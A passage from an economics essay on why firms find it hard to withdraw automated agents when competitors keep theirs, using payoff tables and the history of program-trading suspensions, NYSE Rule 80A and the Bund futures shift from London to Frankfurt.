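# Why firms struggle to withdraw automated agents once competitors use them: lessons from electronic trading

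## What it means to withdraw an automated agent when rivals keep theirs

An automated agent is software that takes consequential actions for a firm, such as placing orders, setting prices or answering customers, without a person approving each one. Trading firms have run such software against each other since the 1980s, and companies in other industries now do the same with agents built on general-purpose AI models. A firm that later wants to stop sometimes cannot do so alone, because rivals that keep their software would take its business. People often make this argument without distinguishing between several situations that look alike from inside the firm but call for different remedies.

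A market maker is a trader who continuously offers to buy and sell a stock. Its offers sit in the exchange's order book, a running list of bids (offers to buy) and asks (offers to sell). Exchanges generally match them by what Romero (2015), in *The Need for (Trading) Speed*, calls price-time priority, under which the best price trades first and, among equal prices, the earliest order does. If a market maker bids $20.00 and asks $20.02, it earns the two-cent difference, called the spread, when one investor sells to it and another buys from it. But if news suddenly raises the stock's value to $20.10 while the old ask is still in the book, a faster trader buys at $20.02 and the market maker loses eight cents a share. The spread has to cover losses on such stale quotes, and these losses are also why trading firms spend so much on speed.

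Suppose the managers no longer trust the program that sets these quotes and hand the job back to people. A person takes seconds to cancel a stale quote, while a program takes a tiny fraction of a second, so the firm would have to quote a wider spread to protect itself, perhaps $19.97 to $20.05. Under price priority, orders would then go to rivals still quoting $20.00 and $20.02.

### Pause, withdrawal and exit

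A firm can stop using a trading program by pausing it, withdrawing it or exiting the business, and it can be free to do one of these but not another. A firm that pauses a program stops it for seconds to days and expects to switch the same program back on. A firm that withdraws it makes a lasting decision to do the task without the program while staying in the business, which here means having people set the quotes. A firm that exits gives up market making altogether.

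A firm may not even be able to choose how long to pause its automated agent. FINRA, the body that oversees brokers in the United States, runs a quoting venue called the Alternative Display Facility. Under FINRA's *6276. Voluntary Termination of Registration*, a market maker there that withdraws its quotes in a security and does not restore them within five minutes ends its registration in that security. Unless it has an accepted excuse, it cannot register again for twenty business days. Because the rule applies to quotes rather than software, a firm whose staff can post quotes by hand could leave its program off all week. A firm without such staff would have to restart the program within five minutes to keep its registration.

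A firm may be able to leave a market even when it cannot stay there without its automated agent. Interactive Brokers was a pioneer of automated options market making, which its chairman, Thomas Peterffy, says it began in the mid-1980s. In March 2017 it announced that it would close that business worldwide. Peterffy said in The Trade's *Interactive Brokers shuts down options market making business* that large firms now bought retail investors' orders so they could fill them themselves, and that joining them would create a conflict of interest. FinanceFeeds' *Interactive Brokers’ market making segment feels impact of options business wind-down* puts the one-time costs at about $22 million, mainly written-down exchange trading rights. The firm's complaint was about who got the orders, and it did not go back to pricing options by hand.

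### Three reasons a firm might not withdraw

The argument about withdrawal needs only two firms, each of which can use people or deploy an automated agent. In each cell of the table below, the first number is the firm's yearly profit and the second is its rival's. The numbers are invented, and only their ranking matters.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each firm gains by deploying whatever the other does, though both would earn more if neither did:

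| | Rival uses people | Rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm uses people** | 6, 6 | 2, 8 |
| **Firm deploys** | 8, 2 | 4, 4 |

Deploying an agent adds 2 to the firm's profit whether the rival uses people (8 instead of 6) or also deploys (4 instead of 2). Both firms therefore deploy, and each earns 4. The rival's deployment lowers the firm's profit by 4 but doesn't change its best choice. Managers in this position may sincerely say that competitors forced them to deploy, but they would have deployed anyway, and first if they could. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models layoffs this way, which is why non-binding promises of restraint achieve nothing in its model.

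So the familiar claim that a firm cannot hold back "once competitors deploy" does not, strictly, describe a prisoner's dilemma. It describes strategic complements, where rivals' use of a technology raises the firm's own gain from using it, and it needs the effect to be strong enough to reverse the firm's choice:

| | Rival uses people | Rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm uses people** | 6, 6 | 2, 5 |
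| **Firm deploys** | 5, 2 | 4, 4 |

Here a firm that deploys agents alone loses 1, and a firm that withdraws them alone loses 2. Both outcomes on the diagonal are therefore stable. If both firms start with people, they keep them. If both start with agents, they keep those, even though each earns 4 and would earn 6 if both used people.

Banerjee and Wang (2026) derive such a table in *The Reverse Big Push*, using the example of local service firms such as law offices and design studios. Every firm already uses a generative AI model and chooses whether to keep a full team of specialists to work with the model or let it take over much of the team's work. With a full team, the firm keeps more of each sales dollar after paying for the AI, but salaries are a fixed cost, so keeping the team pays only when sales are high. Those sales depend partly on the wages that other firms' teams spend in the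 same market. The gain from keeping a team is the extra share of each dollar kept, times the firm's sales, minus the payroll that automation would save.

In an illustrative example that fits their equations, a firm sells 53 if all firms keep teams and 47 if none do. With a team, it keeps 70 percent of sales and pays 10 in salaries; automated, it keeps 50 percent and pays no salaries. When every firm has a team, each earns 27.1, and one that automated alone would earn 26.5. When every firm has automated, each earns 23.5, and one that rebuilt its team alone would earn 22.9, so no firm switches in either case.

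If firms in this example consider only current profit, they rebuild their teams when more than half the teams are still in place and automate when fewer are. This tipping point is very sensitive to how well the AI works unattended. If a slight improvement lets an automated firm keep 51 percent of its sales instead of 50, the tipping point rises from half to about 94 percent. Keeping all the teams is still a stable outcome and the more profitable one, but a small minority of automated firms is now enough to lead the rest to automate. If firms look ahead, the same starting point can lead to either outcome, depending on what each firm expects the others to do.

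Banerjee and Wang argue that temporary support can be enough to sustain restraint in their model, which has two stable outcomes, because firms with teams will keep them once most others have teams too. In a prisoner's dilemma, automating is more profitable whatever rivals do, so a tax or subsidy has to stay in force for as long as anyone wants restraint.

Then there is the possibility that the software is simply better:

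| | Rival uses people | Rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm uses people** | 6, 6 | 5, 9 |
| **Firm deploys** | 9, 5 | 8, 8 |

A firm that withdraws alone sees its payoff fall from 8 to 5, the largest loss in any of the three tables. But the firms are not trapped, because both would also be worse off if they withdrew together, so they have no good reason to agree to do it.

It is hard to prove a trap from one firm's experience, because a firm that withdraws alone loses money in all three tables. A company that switched off its agent and lost customers would fit each table equally well.

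The tables also leave out customers. In the prisoner's dilemma, each firm earns 2 less than it could have, and that money may have been wasted or may have gone to buyers as lower prices. Market makers stuck with software that narrows their spreads have reason to complain, but investors who trade at those spreads may be better off.

### When rivals' deployment makes leaving easier

Rivals' use can also lower a firm's gain from deploying, in which case economists call the choices strategic substitutes. Suppose again that two firms using people earn 6 each, and that a firm deploying alone earns 9 while its rival earns 5. If both deploy, however, they compete for the same opportunities and earn only 4 each. A firm that then withdraws alone gains, going from 4 to 5, but its rival gains more, going from 4 to 9. Each firm would therefore prefer that the other withdraw, so both may keep their agents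 for a while. A pact to withdraw together would be fragile, because a firm that broke it alone would earn 9 instead of 6.

One technology can move from one pattern to the other as it spreads. Biais, Foucault and Moinas (2011), in *Equilibrium High Frequency Trading*, model institutions that can pay a fixed cost to become fast, which lets them see news before slower traders and find trading opportunities more reliably. As more institutions become fast, orders carry more information and prices move further against whoever is trading. Profits fall for fast and slow institutions alike, but whether the next one invests depends on the gap between fast and slow profits.

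When few firms are fast, each of them trades on every piece of news, while slow firms trade only when they find an opportunity. Each additional fast firm worsens prices, which hurts fast firms more because they trade more often. The advantage of being fast shrinks, so investments in speed are substitutes. At a higher level of fast trading, prices are so bad that a fast firm trades only when the news and its own needs point the same way, which happens half the time. If slow firms find an opportunity more than half the time, they now trade more often than fast firms, so each additional fast firm hurts them more. The advantage of being fast then grows, and investments become complements. In one of the paper's numerical examples, the same cost of becoming fast supports three outcomes: no institutions are fast, 28.5 percent are, or all are.

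Size also matters in this model, because a large institution can spread the fixed cost over many markets and a small one cannot. Small institutions therefore stay slow, and they stop trading once enough of their rivals trade fast.

Firms can invest too much in speed without being caught in a trap. Biais, Foucault and Moinas (2015) conclude in *Equilibrium fast trading*, the published version of the model, that institutions overinvest because they ignore the harm to others. In the 2011 draft, this can also happen when investments in speed are substitutes, with only one possible outcome and no self-fulfilling rush.

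### Costs of going back that do not depend on rivals

A firm usually can't go back to using people as cheaply as it replaced them, though the discussion so far assumes it can. Lock-in is when leaving a technology costs more than never adopting it would have. Even a firm with no competitors can be locked in.

The best-documented example here is a Northern European accounting firm with nearly 1,000 employees, which Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023) studied in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*. For seven years, the firm had used a specialised program to calculate the depreciation of clients' assets and fill in the tax reports. The accountants were legally responsible for the reports but came to submit them largely unchecked. In 2015 the firm dropped the program to simplify its computer systems, and its staff went back to doing the work in spreadsheets.

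After the firm withdrew the program, its accountants could no longer do the work themselves. Some months later, the tax agency and clients began asking about balance sheets that did not match, because nobody had made an adjustment that the program used to make automatically. Some accountants had not known that the step existed. The one employee responsible for maintaining the expertise had left soon after the decision to withdraw the program, so the firm had to bring in consultants from the program's supplier to trace the errors. It then introduced compulsory training, workshops and home-made manuals, and skills were clearly recovering by mid-2017. This account covers one firm and relies mainly on interviews, so it doesn't establish how common the problem is, but it does show that withdrawal can hurt a firm badly even when rivals do nothing.

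A firm that withdraws an agent may face costs beyond lost skill. It may have rebuilt its other processes around the agent's output, signed contracts with the supplier, or promised customers response times that no human team can meet. These costs can remain even after firms escape the trap. In the table for strategic complements, a joint return to people is worth 2 a year to each firm, so if rebuilding costs 5, it takes two and a half years to pay off. Never deploying the agent would have delivered the same profit without that expense. When Banerjee and Wang add rebuilding costs, they find that even a planner who could direct every firm should sometimes let automation continue to its end, because too few teams survive to repay the expense.

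### What evidence would tell the cases apart

A firm's losses after withdrawing alone settle little, so the useful evidence comes from other moments: before rivals deploy, and during and after a stop that binds everyone. For the payoffs used above, and leaving switching costs aside, the predictions are:

| | Before the rival deploys | Profits during a joint stop | When the joint stop ends |
|---|---|---|---|
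| **Prisoner's dilemma** | Firm deploys | Rise | Both redeploy |
| **Strategic complements, two stable outcomes** | Firm holds back | Rise | Both stay out, if each expects the other to |
| **Simply better** | Firm deploys | Fall | Both redeploy |
| **Strategic substitutes** | Firm deploys | Fall for a firm that was deploying alone | One redeploys, the other may not |

Real stops are rarely this simple, and switching costs can produce the same behavior as pressure from rivals. Firms might leave their agents off after a joint stop only because restarting is expensive, or keep them running only because they have no staff left who can do the work. New entrants help separate these explanations because they have no old staff to rehire and no old system to scrap. If they also choose software, lost skills cannot be the whole explanation.

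Accelerating adoption doesn't by itself show that firms are responding to their rivals, because adoption also accelerates when a technology gets cheaper or better for everyone. Biais and colleagues suggest checking whether the number of trading desks equipped for algorithmic trading grows faster as more desks have it, which could be done with existing data from EBS, a foreign-exchange platform. They also note that the level of fast trading, the volume of trade and the information in prices all influence each other, so a researcher needs an outside event that changes how many firms are fast without changing anything else that matters to them. A rule that stopped some firms from trading fast but exempted their competitors would come close.

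## Program trading from 1987 to 2007: voluntary suspensions and an exchange rule

Between 1988 and 2007, the use of a computerized trading strategy in the American stock market was limited in two ways. First, several of Wall Street's largest firms voluntarily gave it up for themselves, while other traders kept using it. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) then restricted it for everyone on days of large price moves, and eventually dropped the restriction.

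The strategy was index arbitrage, which means trading a basket of stocks against a futures contract on the same index to profit from a gap between their prices. It was the most popular form of program trading, which means buying or selling a large basket of stocks as one order, usually by computer.

### How an index-arbitrage trade works

An index future is a contract that pays according to the level of a stock index, such as the Standard & Poor's 500 (S&P 500), on a set date. Buying an S&P 500 future gives an investor nearly the same exposure as buying all 500 stocks. Until the contract expires, the investor keeps the cash and earns interest on it, but collects no dividends. The future's price should therefore be about the price of the stocks plus that interest, minus the dividends.

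Suppose the stocks in the index cost 330, interest until expiry comes to 7 and dividends come to 3. A fair price for the future is then 334. If it trades at 331, a firm that already owns the stocks can sell them at 330, buy the future at 331, and buy the stocks back when the contract expires. It gains 3 points wherever the market goes:

| | Index ends at 300 | Index ends at 360 |
|---|---|---|
| Stocks, sold at 330 and bought back | +30 | −30 |
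| Future, bought at 331 | −31 | +29 |
| Interest earned less dividends missed | +4 | +4 |
| **Gain** | **+3** | **+3** |

These prices are hypothetical, though the index was near 330 in October 1989. An S&P 500 contract was then worth $500 per index point, so a firm that sold $16.5 million of stock and bought 100 contracts would make $150,000 before trading costs.

The hard part is selling hundreds of stocks before their prices move, so firms used computers to do it. Selling the stocks lowers their prices and buying the future raises its price, until the gap closes and the next firm has nothing to trade. Index arbitrage therefore looks like a case of strategic substitutes, because if some firms leave, the gaps should last longer and be more profitable for those that stay.

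Accounts differ on how much the computers decided. Newspapers described machines that spotted price gaps and directed the trading. Furbush's *Program Trading in Context*, an economist's defense of the practice, draws on visits to several trading floors where people decided when to run a program and computers mostly placed the hundreds of orders in it. A firm that suspended program trading did not go on doing index arbitrage by hand. It remained a broker, so the suspension was closer to leaving one small line of business than to removing automation from work the firm still did.

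### The suspensions of 1988

Program trades made up 18.9 percent of NYSE volume on October 19, 1987, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 508 points. The market-regulation staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) concluded that program trading had made the fall faster and worse. Furbush, then an SEC economist, compared five-minute intervals and found that prices did not systematically fall further in those with heavier program selling. But many investors blamed program trading, and brokers depend on investors' commissions.

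Some customers acted quickly. Robert Kirby ran a $15 billion investment fund in Los Angeles and had served on the Brady Commission, the presidential panel that studied the crash. In January 1988 he said he had cut his business with Goldman Sachs, Merrill Lynch, Morgan Stanley and Salomon Brothers by 20 to 25 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kirby Partially Boycotts 3 Brokerages*. He complained that a broker trading for itself could exploit what it knew about its customers' orders. The cut probably cost the four firms millions of dollars in commissions. But Kirby still needed the big brokers, and cutting more than 25 percent would have meant worse execution for his own clients.

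Later that month Shearson Lehman Brothers and E. F. Hutton, which were merging, suspended program trading for their own accounts but kept offering it to clients. They cited the worries of clients and of their own brokers, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Controversial Practice Halted by 2 Brokerages*. Neither firm gave up much. Shearson was one of the five or six largest program traders, but one industry analyst said it made very little of its profit that way, and Hutton was a minor participant. Salomon said it would continue and that its clients had not pressed it to stop, although Kirby had publicly named it as one of his four targets.

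Program trading had already declined by then, because investors were nervous and the NYSE had begun to limit it. Robert Gordon, whose firm Twenty-First Securities ran program trades for clients, told the Los Angeles Times that the gaps between futures and stock prices had widened, which raised the potential profit for anyone still trading. His own program business had shrunk nonetheless. The director of futures research at PaineWebber had also noticed wider gaps. The gaps would widen in this way if different firms' program trades were strategic substitutes, but two industry remarks are weak evidence, and a nervous market can widen price gaps by itself.

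In May 1988, Salomon, Morgan Stanley, PaineWebber, Kidder Peabody and Bear Stearns suspended program trading for their own accounts, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *5 Brokerages Suspend Own Program Trades*. All five called their suspensions temporary. Merrill Lynch, Goldman Sachs, First Boston, Prudential-Bache and Shearson had already given up index arbitrage, so hardly any major Wall Street firm still did it for its own account.

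None of the firms had changed its mind about the practice. Alan Greenberg, chairman of Bear Stearns, said index arbitrage was "good for everybody" and supplied liquidity, meaning it helped others find someone to trade with. The firms implied that they were giving way to criticism and trying to prevent regulation. A day later, *CFTC Votes to Allow 2 New Index Futures*, in the Los Angeles Times, attributed the suspensions to customers' concerns about volatility.

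The firms also said they were giving up very little. Salomon put its own-account index arbitrage at less than 0.2 percent of revenue, and Morgan Stanley put it at about 0.5 percent of first-quarter revenue. Perrin Long, an analyst at Lipper Analytical Securities, agreed that revenue would hardly suffer but thought that pretax profit at the two firms could fall by as much as 10 to 20 percent, partly because their other businesses were doing badly. Unnamed sources told the Los Angeles Times that program trading had recently produced all of Salomon's profit from trading stocks. The revenue figures understate the effect on profit because a brokerage spends much of its revenue on salaries, offices and interest, while arbitrage needs few people. Even so, losing 10 to 20 percent of one year's profit would not drive a large firm out of business, and a market maker that can no longer quote competitive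 prices is in a much worse position.

Four of the five firms kept running program trades for clients, who by then accounted for perhaps more than half of the activity. A broker that stops trading for itself gives up its own trading profits, but if it refuses a pension fund's program trades, the fund can take all its orders to another broker. One critic, the Los Angeles money manager Robert Nichols, said voluntary absence was no answer while big pension funds carried on. Only Bear Stearns stopped for clients as well, and Greenberg asked why a firm would "create a subterfuge" by stopping only for itself.

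Program trading continued through the summer, making up 10 percent of members' trading on the NYSE in July and 8 percent in August, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NYSE Program Stock Trading Dips in August*. Morgan Stanley ranked first in both months, and PaineWebber and Bear Stearns were in August's top five. The figures cover all basket trades, including those for clients, so they don't show that any of the three had broken its pledge. Susquehanna Investment Group, which had not announced a suspension, ranked second. One of its executives said growing competition had cut into profits and some firms were "backing away", so some of the restraint that summer may have had little to do with public opinion.

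### Resumptions and the Kemper boycott

By September 1989 three of the five firms were trading for themselves again. The Los Angeles Times reported in *3 Major Brokerages to Curb Program Trading Activity* that Morgan Stanley, Bear Stearns and Kidder were among that month's top four index-arbitrage traders, with 107 million shares between them. Some of that volume may have been for clients, but in late October all three announced that they would stop trading for their own accounts, as they had done seventeen months earlier.

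| Firm | Own-account index arbitrage before October 1989 | Late October 1989 |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | Stopped after the 1987 crash | Still stopped, trades for clients |
| PaineWebber | Stopped in May 1988 | Still stopped, now stops for clients too |
| Merrill Lynch | Stopped by January 1988 | Still stopped, now stops for clients too |
| Morgan Stanley | Stopped in May 1988, later resumed | Stops again, trades for clients |
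| Bear Stearns | Stopped in May 1988 (also for clients), later resumed | Stops again, trades for clients |
| Kidder, Peabody | Stopped in May 1988, later resumed | Stops again, trades for clients |

Shearson's record is less clear. The Christian Science Monitor's *Program Trading Draws Fire* in November 1989 listed it among firms that had just decided to stop program trading for their own accounts. But the same list includes Merrill Lynch, which had stopped almost two years earlier.

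The newspaper reports from October 1989 give neither dates nor reasons for the three resumptions. The firms may have feared falling behind competitors, or they may have gone back because the criticism had died down and the trades were profitable. In a prisoner's dilemma, all six firms should have gone back, and with strategic complements they should have moved together. The split fits strategic substitutes, which allow some firms to return while others stay out. Six firms are too few to settle the matter, however, and they had different customers. PaineWebber and Merrill Lynch, which stayed out, served large numbers of small investors and had more to gain from pleasing them, but Goldman Sachs also stayed out and did not serve many small investors.

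The Dow fell 190 points on October 13, 1989, and program trading was back in the news. On Wednesday, October 25, Kemper Financial Services, a large Chicago money manager, said it would stop using Morgan Stanley, Bear Stearns, Oppenheimer and Kidder as brokers because they still did program trading for themselves. The first three agreed to stop on Friday, and Kemper said it would use them again. Kidder followed on Monday, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Merrill Lynch, Kidder Peabody Curb Program Trades*.

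Kemper's boycott gave each firm a reason to stop trading for itself whatever its rivals did, because only firms that stopped would keep Kemper's commissions. Stephen Timbers, Kemper's chief investment officer, also credited a "groundswell" of protest from the firms' own stockbrokers, whose customers were leaving the market. James Cayne, president of Bear Stearns, said that many major clients disliked the practice.

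Kemper could threaten to withdraw all its business, whereas Kirby had threatened to withdraw only a quarter. The earlier suspensions may explain the difference. Two of Kirby's four targets, Goldman Sachs and Merrill Lynch, had since stopped program trading for their own accounts, so customers who objected to the practice now had large brokers to move to. If this explanation is right, each firm that stopped made it easier for customers to punish the rest. That would have counteracted the wider price gaps, which rewarded firms that kept trading.

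Abstaining could also be a selling point. Dean Witter Reynolds, which had given up the strategy earlier in 1989, sent more than two million clients a letter criticizing program trading. Merrill Lynch went further than most and stopped executing index arbitrage for clients, though it had handled 12.8 million shares of it in September. Its chairman and president said the causes of volatility were "far more complex" than one strategy, but conceded that the public blamed index arbitrage. They said the firm would resume once they were satisfied that controls were effective. In October 1989 Bear Stearns stopped only for its own account, although in May 1988 it had stopped for clients too and Greenberg had mocked firms that did not.

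The Christian Science Monitor's *Program Traders Defend Practice* reported that program traders expected the practice to survive largely intact, as it had after 1987. They were right, partly because new firms entered the business. Nomura Securities, the American arm of a Japanese broker, topped the exchange's rankings one week in April, probably of 1991, with 10.6 million shares of index arbitrage, as WatersTechnology's *Core Dump* reported. That was close to the weekly pace of Morgan Stanley, the market leader, in September 1989. Nomura was planning to expand the group that traded for its own account.

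The older firms also went back to trading baskets for themselves, or never stopped for long. In one week of September 2001, Morgan Stanley and Credit Suisse First Boston, the successor to First Boston, did most of their program trading for their own accounts, according to Mondo Visione's *Program Trading Averaged 23.2 Percent of NYSE Volume* (2001). These figures cover all program trading, so they don't show how much of it was index arbitrage.

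A large firm could evidently stop its own index arbitrage without its rivals' cooperation, and some firms stayed out for well over a year. But this didn't end the strategy's use in the market, because clients, specialist firms and newcomers could all continue it.

### Rule 80A

Soon after the 1987 crash, the NYSE asked all its members not to use SuperDot, its electronic order system, for index arbitrage, according to WatersTechnology's *Trading Technology At The Crossroads*. It later lifted that restriction. In January 1988 it tested a milder version, asking members to keep program trades off the system once the Dow had moved 75 points from the previous close. In April 1988 the SEC approved Rule 80A, which lowered the threshold to 50 points. Firms could still send orders to the trading floor by hand, which was slower and more expensive.

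The exchange then added the "sidecar". If S&P 500 futures fell 12 points below their previous close, the order system set program trades aside for five minutes, matched buyers with sellers, and reported any imbalance to the specialists, the exchange's designated market makers for each stock. The sidecar first took effect on October 13, 1989, alongside a slowdown in futures trading, one of the market-wide circuit breakers that followed the crash. Some traders tried to get around the sidecar with manual orders, but these were not substantial, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Program Trades Not a Big Factor*.

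The restrictions made index arbitrage nearly impossible that afternoon, and one trader said that futures at one point stood nine points below the stocks. With the interest and dividends in the example above, that gap would have been worth 13 points to anyone who could complete both halves of the trade. Such a gap is the predicted effect of removing arbitrage traders, but few could profit from it because the restrictions applied to everyone on the exchange.

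Congress was now considering giving the SEC power to ban program trading in volatile periods. In February 1990 the NYSE proposed a stricter Rule 80A, and most comment letters asked the SEC to reject it, as WatersTechnology's *Proposed Curbs On Programs Meet Opposition* reported. The exchange adopted the rule in July 1990 for a one-year trial and made it permanent in 1991.

Under the new version, once the Dow had fallen 50 points, index-arbitrage traders could sell S&P 500 stocks only on an uptick, meaning at a price above the last different price. Suppose a stock had just traded at $40, down from $40.125. An ordinary investor could sell at $40, but an index-arbitrage trader had to wait for a buyer willing to pay more. After a 50-point rise, index-arbitrage traders could buy only at a price below the last different price. The limits ended when the Dow returned to within 25 points of the previous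 close, or at the end of the day.

This still allowed index arbitrage but made it risky. In the example above, the firm could buy its futures immediately but would then need small price rises in a falling market to fill hundreds of sell orders. Until those orders were filled, it would lose money if prices kept falling.

The rule also closed gaps in the voluntary suspensions. It covered trades for clients as well as for the firm itself, and it applied however an order reached the floor. It did not apply to other exchanges. Furbush noted that the NYSE's share of American stock trading had fallen to 47 percent by number of shares, or 64 percent by value, in 1990, and argued that restrictions would send investors elsewhere.

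### What the rule changed

Overdahl and McMillan (1997), in *Another Day, Another Collar*, compared days under the rule with similar days before it existed. Their test group was 39 occasions between August 1990 and December 1993 when the limits came on in the middle of the trading day. Their control group was 27 days between October 1986 and July 1990 when the Dow also moved 50 points but the rule was not yet in place. They left 1988 out of the control group because the exchange was then limiting use of its order system. They also had the exchange's own records of index-arbitrage trades, so they could measure the activity directly for 90 minutes before and after each trigger. The table shows average trading in the direction that the rule restricted, in millions of dollars:

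| | With the rule: before | With the rule: after | Control days: before | Control days: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling, after a 50-point fall | 124 | 45 | 100 | 130 |
| Of which for clients | 25 | 2 | 34 | 63 |
| Buying, after a 50-point rise | 162 | 44 | 133 | 127 |
| Of which for clients | 35 | 0.6 | 81 | 77 |

On the control days, arbitrage selling grew by 30 percent after the market fell 50 points. The same growth under the rule would have raised selling from $124 million to about $161 million, but it dropped to $45 million, or 28 percent of the expected level. Arbitrage buying was also 28 percent of its expected level, and arbitrage for clients was less than 7 percent.

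The restraint therefore worked in the narrow sense that traders did much less of the restricted activity. It most affected trading for clients, which most firms had exempted from their own suspensions. Overdahl and McMillan suspect that firms trading for themselves had to adjust less. An older rule allowed short sales (sales of borrowed stock) only on an uptick. Large firms with many trading desks found it hard to check at every moment whether a sale was short, so they may already have been placing orders that met the uptick condition.

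The same records suggest that the voluntary suspensions may not have lasted. Just before the limits were triggered, trades for members' own accounts made up about four-fifths of arbitrage selling on days when prices fell and a similar share of arbitrage buying on days when prices rose. On the control days, they made up about two-thirds of the selling and two-fifths of the buying. Firms were therefore doing a lot of index arbitrage for themselves in the early 1990s, but the totals do not show whether the firms that had suspended it had returned or new ones had replaced them.

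The exchange wanted to reduce volatility and restore investors' confidence. The evidence on volatility is mixed. After a 50-point fall, minute-to-minute swings in stock prices shrank by about a third under the rule but grew by more than a quarter on control days. Swings in the futures price did not change significantly. Stock prices may have looked steadier partly because they adjusted more slowly, catching up with the futures market in several small steps instead of one jump.

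Whether or not the rule was in force, prices drifted a little further after the 50-point mark and then, on average, stayed flat for the rest of the 90 minutes, so there was usually no slide for the rule to stop. Overdahl and McMillan did not test the popular claim that the rule had prevented crashes, because they could not derive a refutable version of it from any standard model of trading. An average over 39 fairly ordinary days would in any case be weak evidence about rare crashes.

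On investor confidence, Furbush cited a 1990 NYSE survey in which most investors had never heard of program trading. Respondents ranked it second to last among 13 factors that might worry them, and ranked the honesty of stockbrokers first.

Opponents of the rule had warned that it would separate the stock and futures markets. To test this, Overdahl and McMillan estimated how quickly stock prices responded when the future was out of line with its fair price:

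$$\Delta \text{cash}_t = c + g \cdot be_{t-1} + \text{recent changes in both prices} + e_t$$

Here $\Delta \text{cash}_t$ is the change in the logarithm of the stock index over one minute, and $be_{t-1}$ is the previous minute's basis error, the logarithm of the ratio of the futures price to its fair value. The constant is $c$, and $e_t$ is the residual. The coefficient of interest, $g$, is the fraction of the gap between the futures price and its fair value that a move in stock prices closes each minute. It averaged 0.131 before the limits took effect and 0.073 afterwards, while on control days it barely changed, from 0.109 to 0.104. If the futures price stays constant and the other terms are ignored, half of a gap would close in about five minutes without the limits and about nine with them.

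The stock and futures markets stayed linked even with most of the arbitrage gone. Specialists could see the futures price on their screens and change their quotes before any arbitrage order arrived. Investors who wanted to buy or sell the whole market could also choose whichever market offered the better price, which would pull the prices together too.

Spreads barely changed under the rule, even though it removed two-thirds of arbitrage trading. Arbitrage traders profit at market makers' expense when stock quotes have not caught up with the futures market, so with less arbitrage, market makers should have lost less and narrowed their spreads. After a 50-point fall, the average spread on S&P 500 stocks widened from 0.96 to 1.00 percent of the price under the rule, and from 0.82 to 0.88 percent on control days. Usable spread data survived for only 20 of the 39 occasions, so a small effect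 could have gone unnoticed. Spreads possibly stayed wide because arbitrage orders could return as soon as the limits ended, and specialists still had to guard against them. Total trading was also nearly 30 percent lower on days of falling prices than on the control days, and thinner trading tends to widen spreads.

The joint restraint brought little apparent benefit, even though traders largely obeyed it. If index arbitrage had been a costly race that everyone wanted limited, the savings should have appeared somewhere, and spreads were a likely place. The comparison is limited because the rule applied for only a few hours at a time and firms still had to keep their systems and staff ready. Overdahl and McMillan also did not measure the arbitrage firms' profits. However, they found none of the serious damage to liquidity that Furbush expected.

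### From two percent to repeal

The NYSE had set the threshold in points, so it shrank in percentage terms as the stock market rose. Fifty points was almost 2 percent of the Dow in late October 1989, when the index stood near 2,600, but closer to half a percent by 1998. The limits took effect only nine times in 1993 and 366 times in 1998, more than once per trading day.

In February 1999 the SEC approved a new threshold of 2 percent, which would have cut the 1998 total to 42, according to the SEC's *Order Approving Proposed Rule Change by the New York Stock Exchange, Inc* (1999). The exchange dropped the sidecar at the same time. It said traders had entered few program orders while a sidecar was in effect, and SEC staff had found that it had no discernible effect on the market's fall on October 27, 1997.

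The SEC received three comment letters. In one, Goldman Sachs, Merrill Lynch, Morgan Stanley and Salomon Smith Barney jointly supported the change as a step toward abolishing the rule. All four firms or their predecessors had stopped index arbitrage for their own accounts by May 1988. In October 1989 Goldman had promised to lobby for more limits on program trading, and Merrill Lynch had said it was waiting for effective controls. Firms caught in a prisoner's dilemma should want to keep a rule that binds them all. The letter suggests that by 1999 these firms thought they would do better without it, which is easier to explain if index arbitrage was worth doing and they had suspended it mostly because customers were angry.

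The Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the futures traded, also wanted the limits removed. The investment manager Neuberger Berman, which had campaigned against program trading with full-page newspaper advertisements in 1989, opposed the higher threshold on behalf of small investors. The SEC approved it but doubted that the remaining limits made sense, because they singled out one strategy and might impose needless costs by separating the two markets.

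Rule 80A also covered a shrinking share of computerized trading, because it restricted index arbitrage but almost none of the other program trading. In September 1989, program trading made up 13.8 percent of NYSE volume, and index arbitrage made up 49.9 percent of program trading. In one week of October 2002, program trading made up 32.4 percent of volume, but only 12.5 percent of it was index arbitrage, according to Mondo Visione's *Program Trading Averaged 32.4 Percent of NYSE Volume* (2002). Index arbitrage had therefore fallen from about 7 percent of the exchange's volume to about 4 percent, while other program trading had grown from about 7 percent to 28 percent.

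The exchange repealed the rule in October 2007. In the SEC's *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of Proposed Rule Change* (2007), the exchange said that the limits had not affected volatility and that the market was as likely to reverse direction without them. They had taken effect only once in 2004 and 2005 combined, and 15 times in 2007 up to the filing. The exchange also noted that the rule addressed a single strategy, while the number and variety of strategies had grown markedly in twenty years. The SEC waived the usual 30-day wait, and index-arbitrage traders could again sell into a falling market on the same terms as other traders.

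## How electronic trading became a condition of staying in business, 1990s to 2010

The NYSE repealed Rule 80A in October 2007, shortly after automating most of the work of its trading floor. In 1988 a broker could give up program trading and lose only a small part of its income, but by 2007 a market maker in American stocks could hardly have stayed in business without software. Exchanges had automated first, and traders then had to keep pace with computers.

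### London's floor against Frankfurt's screens

In 1988 the London International Financial Futures and Options Exchange (LIFFE) introduced a future on ten-year German government bonds, known as Bunds. Its traders shouted and signalled orders to each other in a pit, a method called open outcry. The Deutsche Terminbörse (DTB), which a group of German banks founded in Frankfurt in 1990, offered an almost identical contract on screens. People still decided on each trade and typed it in, while the exchange's software matched buyers with sellers.

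London kept most of the trade for years and then lost it within months. In the table, the January 1996 figures come from Breedon and Holland (1997), in *Electronic versus open outcry markets*, and the rest from Pirrong (2005), in *Bund for Glory, or It's a Long Way to Tip a Market*:

| | LIFFE's share of Bund futures | DTB's share |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 76% | 24% |
| January 1996 | 72% | 28% |
| January 1997 | about 65% | about 35% |
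| December 1997 | 60% | 40% |
| January 1998 | under 50% | over 50% |
| June 1998 | under 18% | over 82% |
| July 1998 | under 5% | over 95% |
| October 1998 | under 0.1% | over 99.9% |

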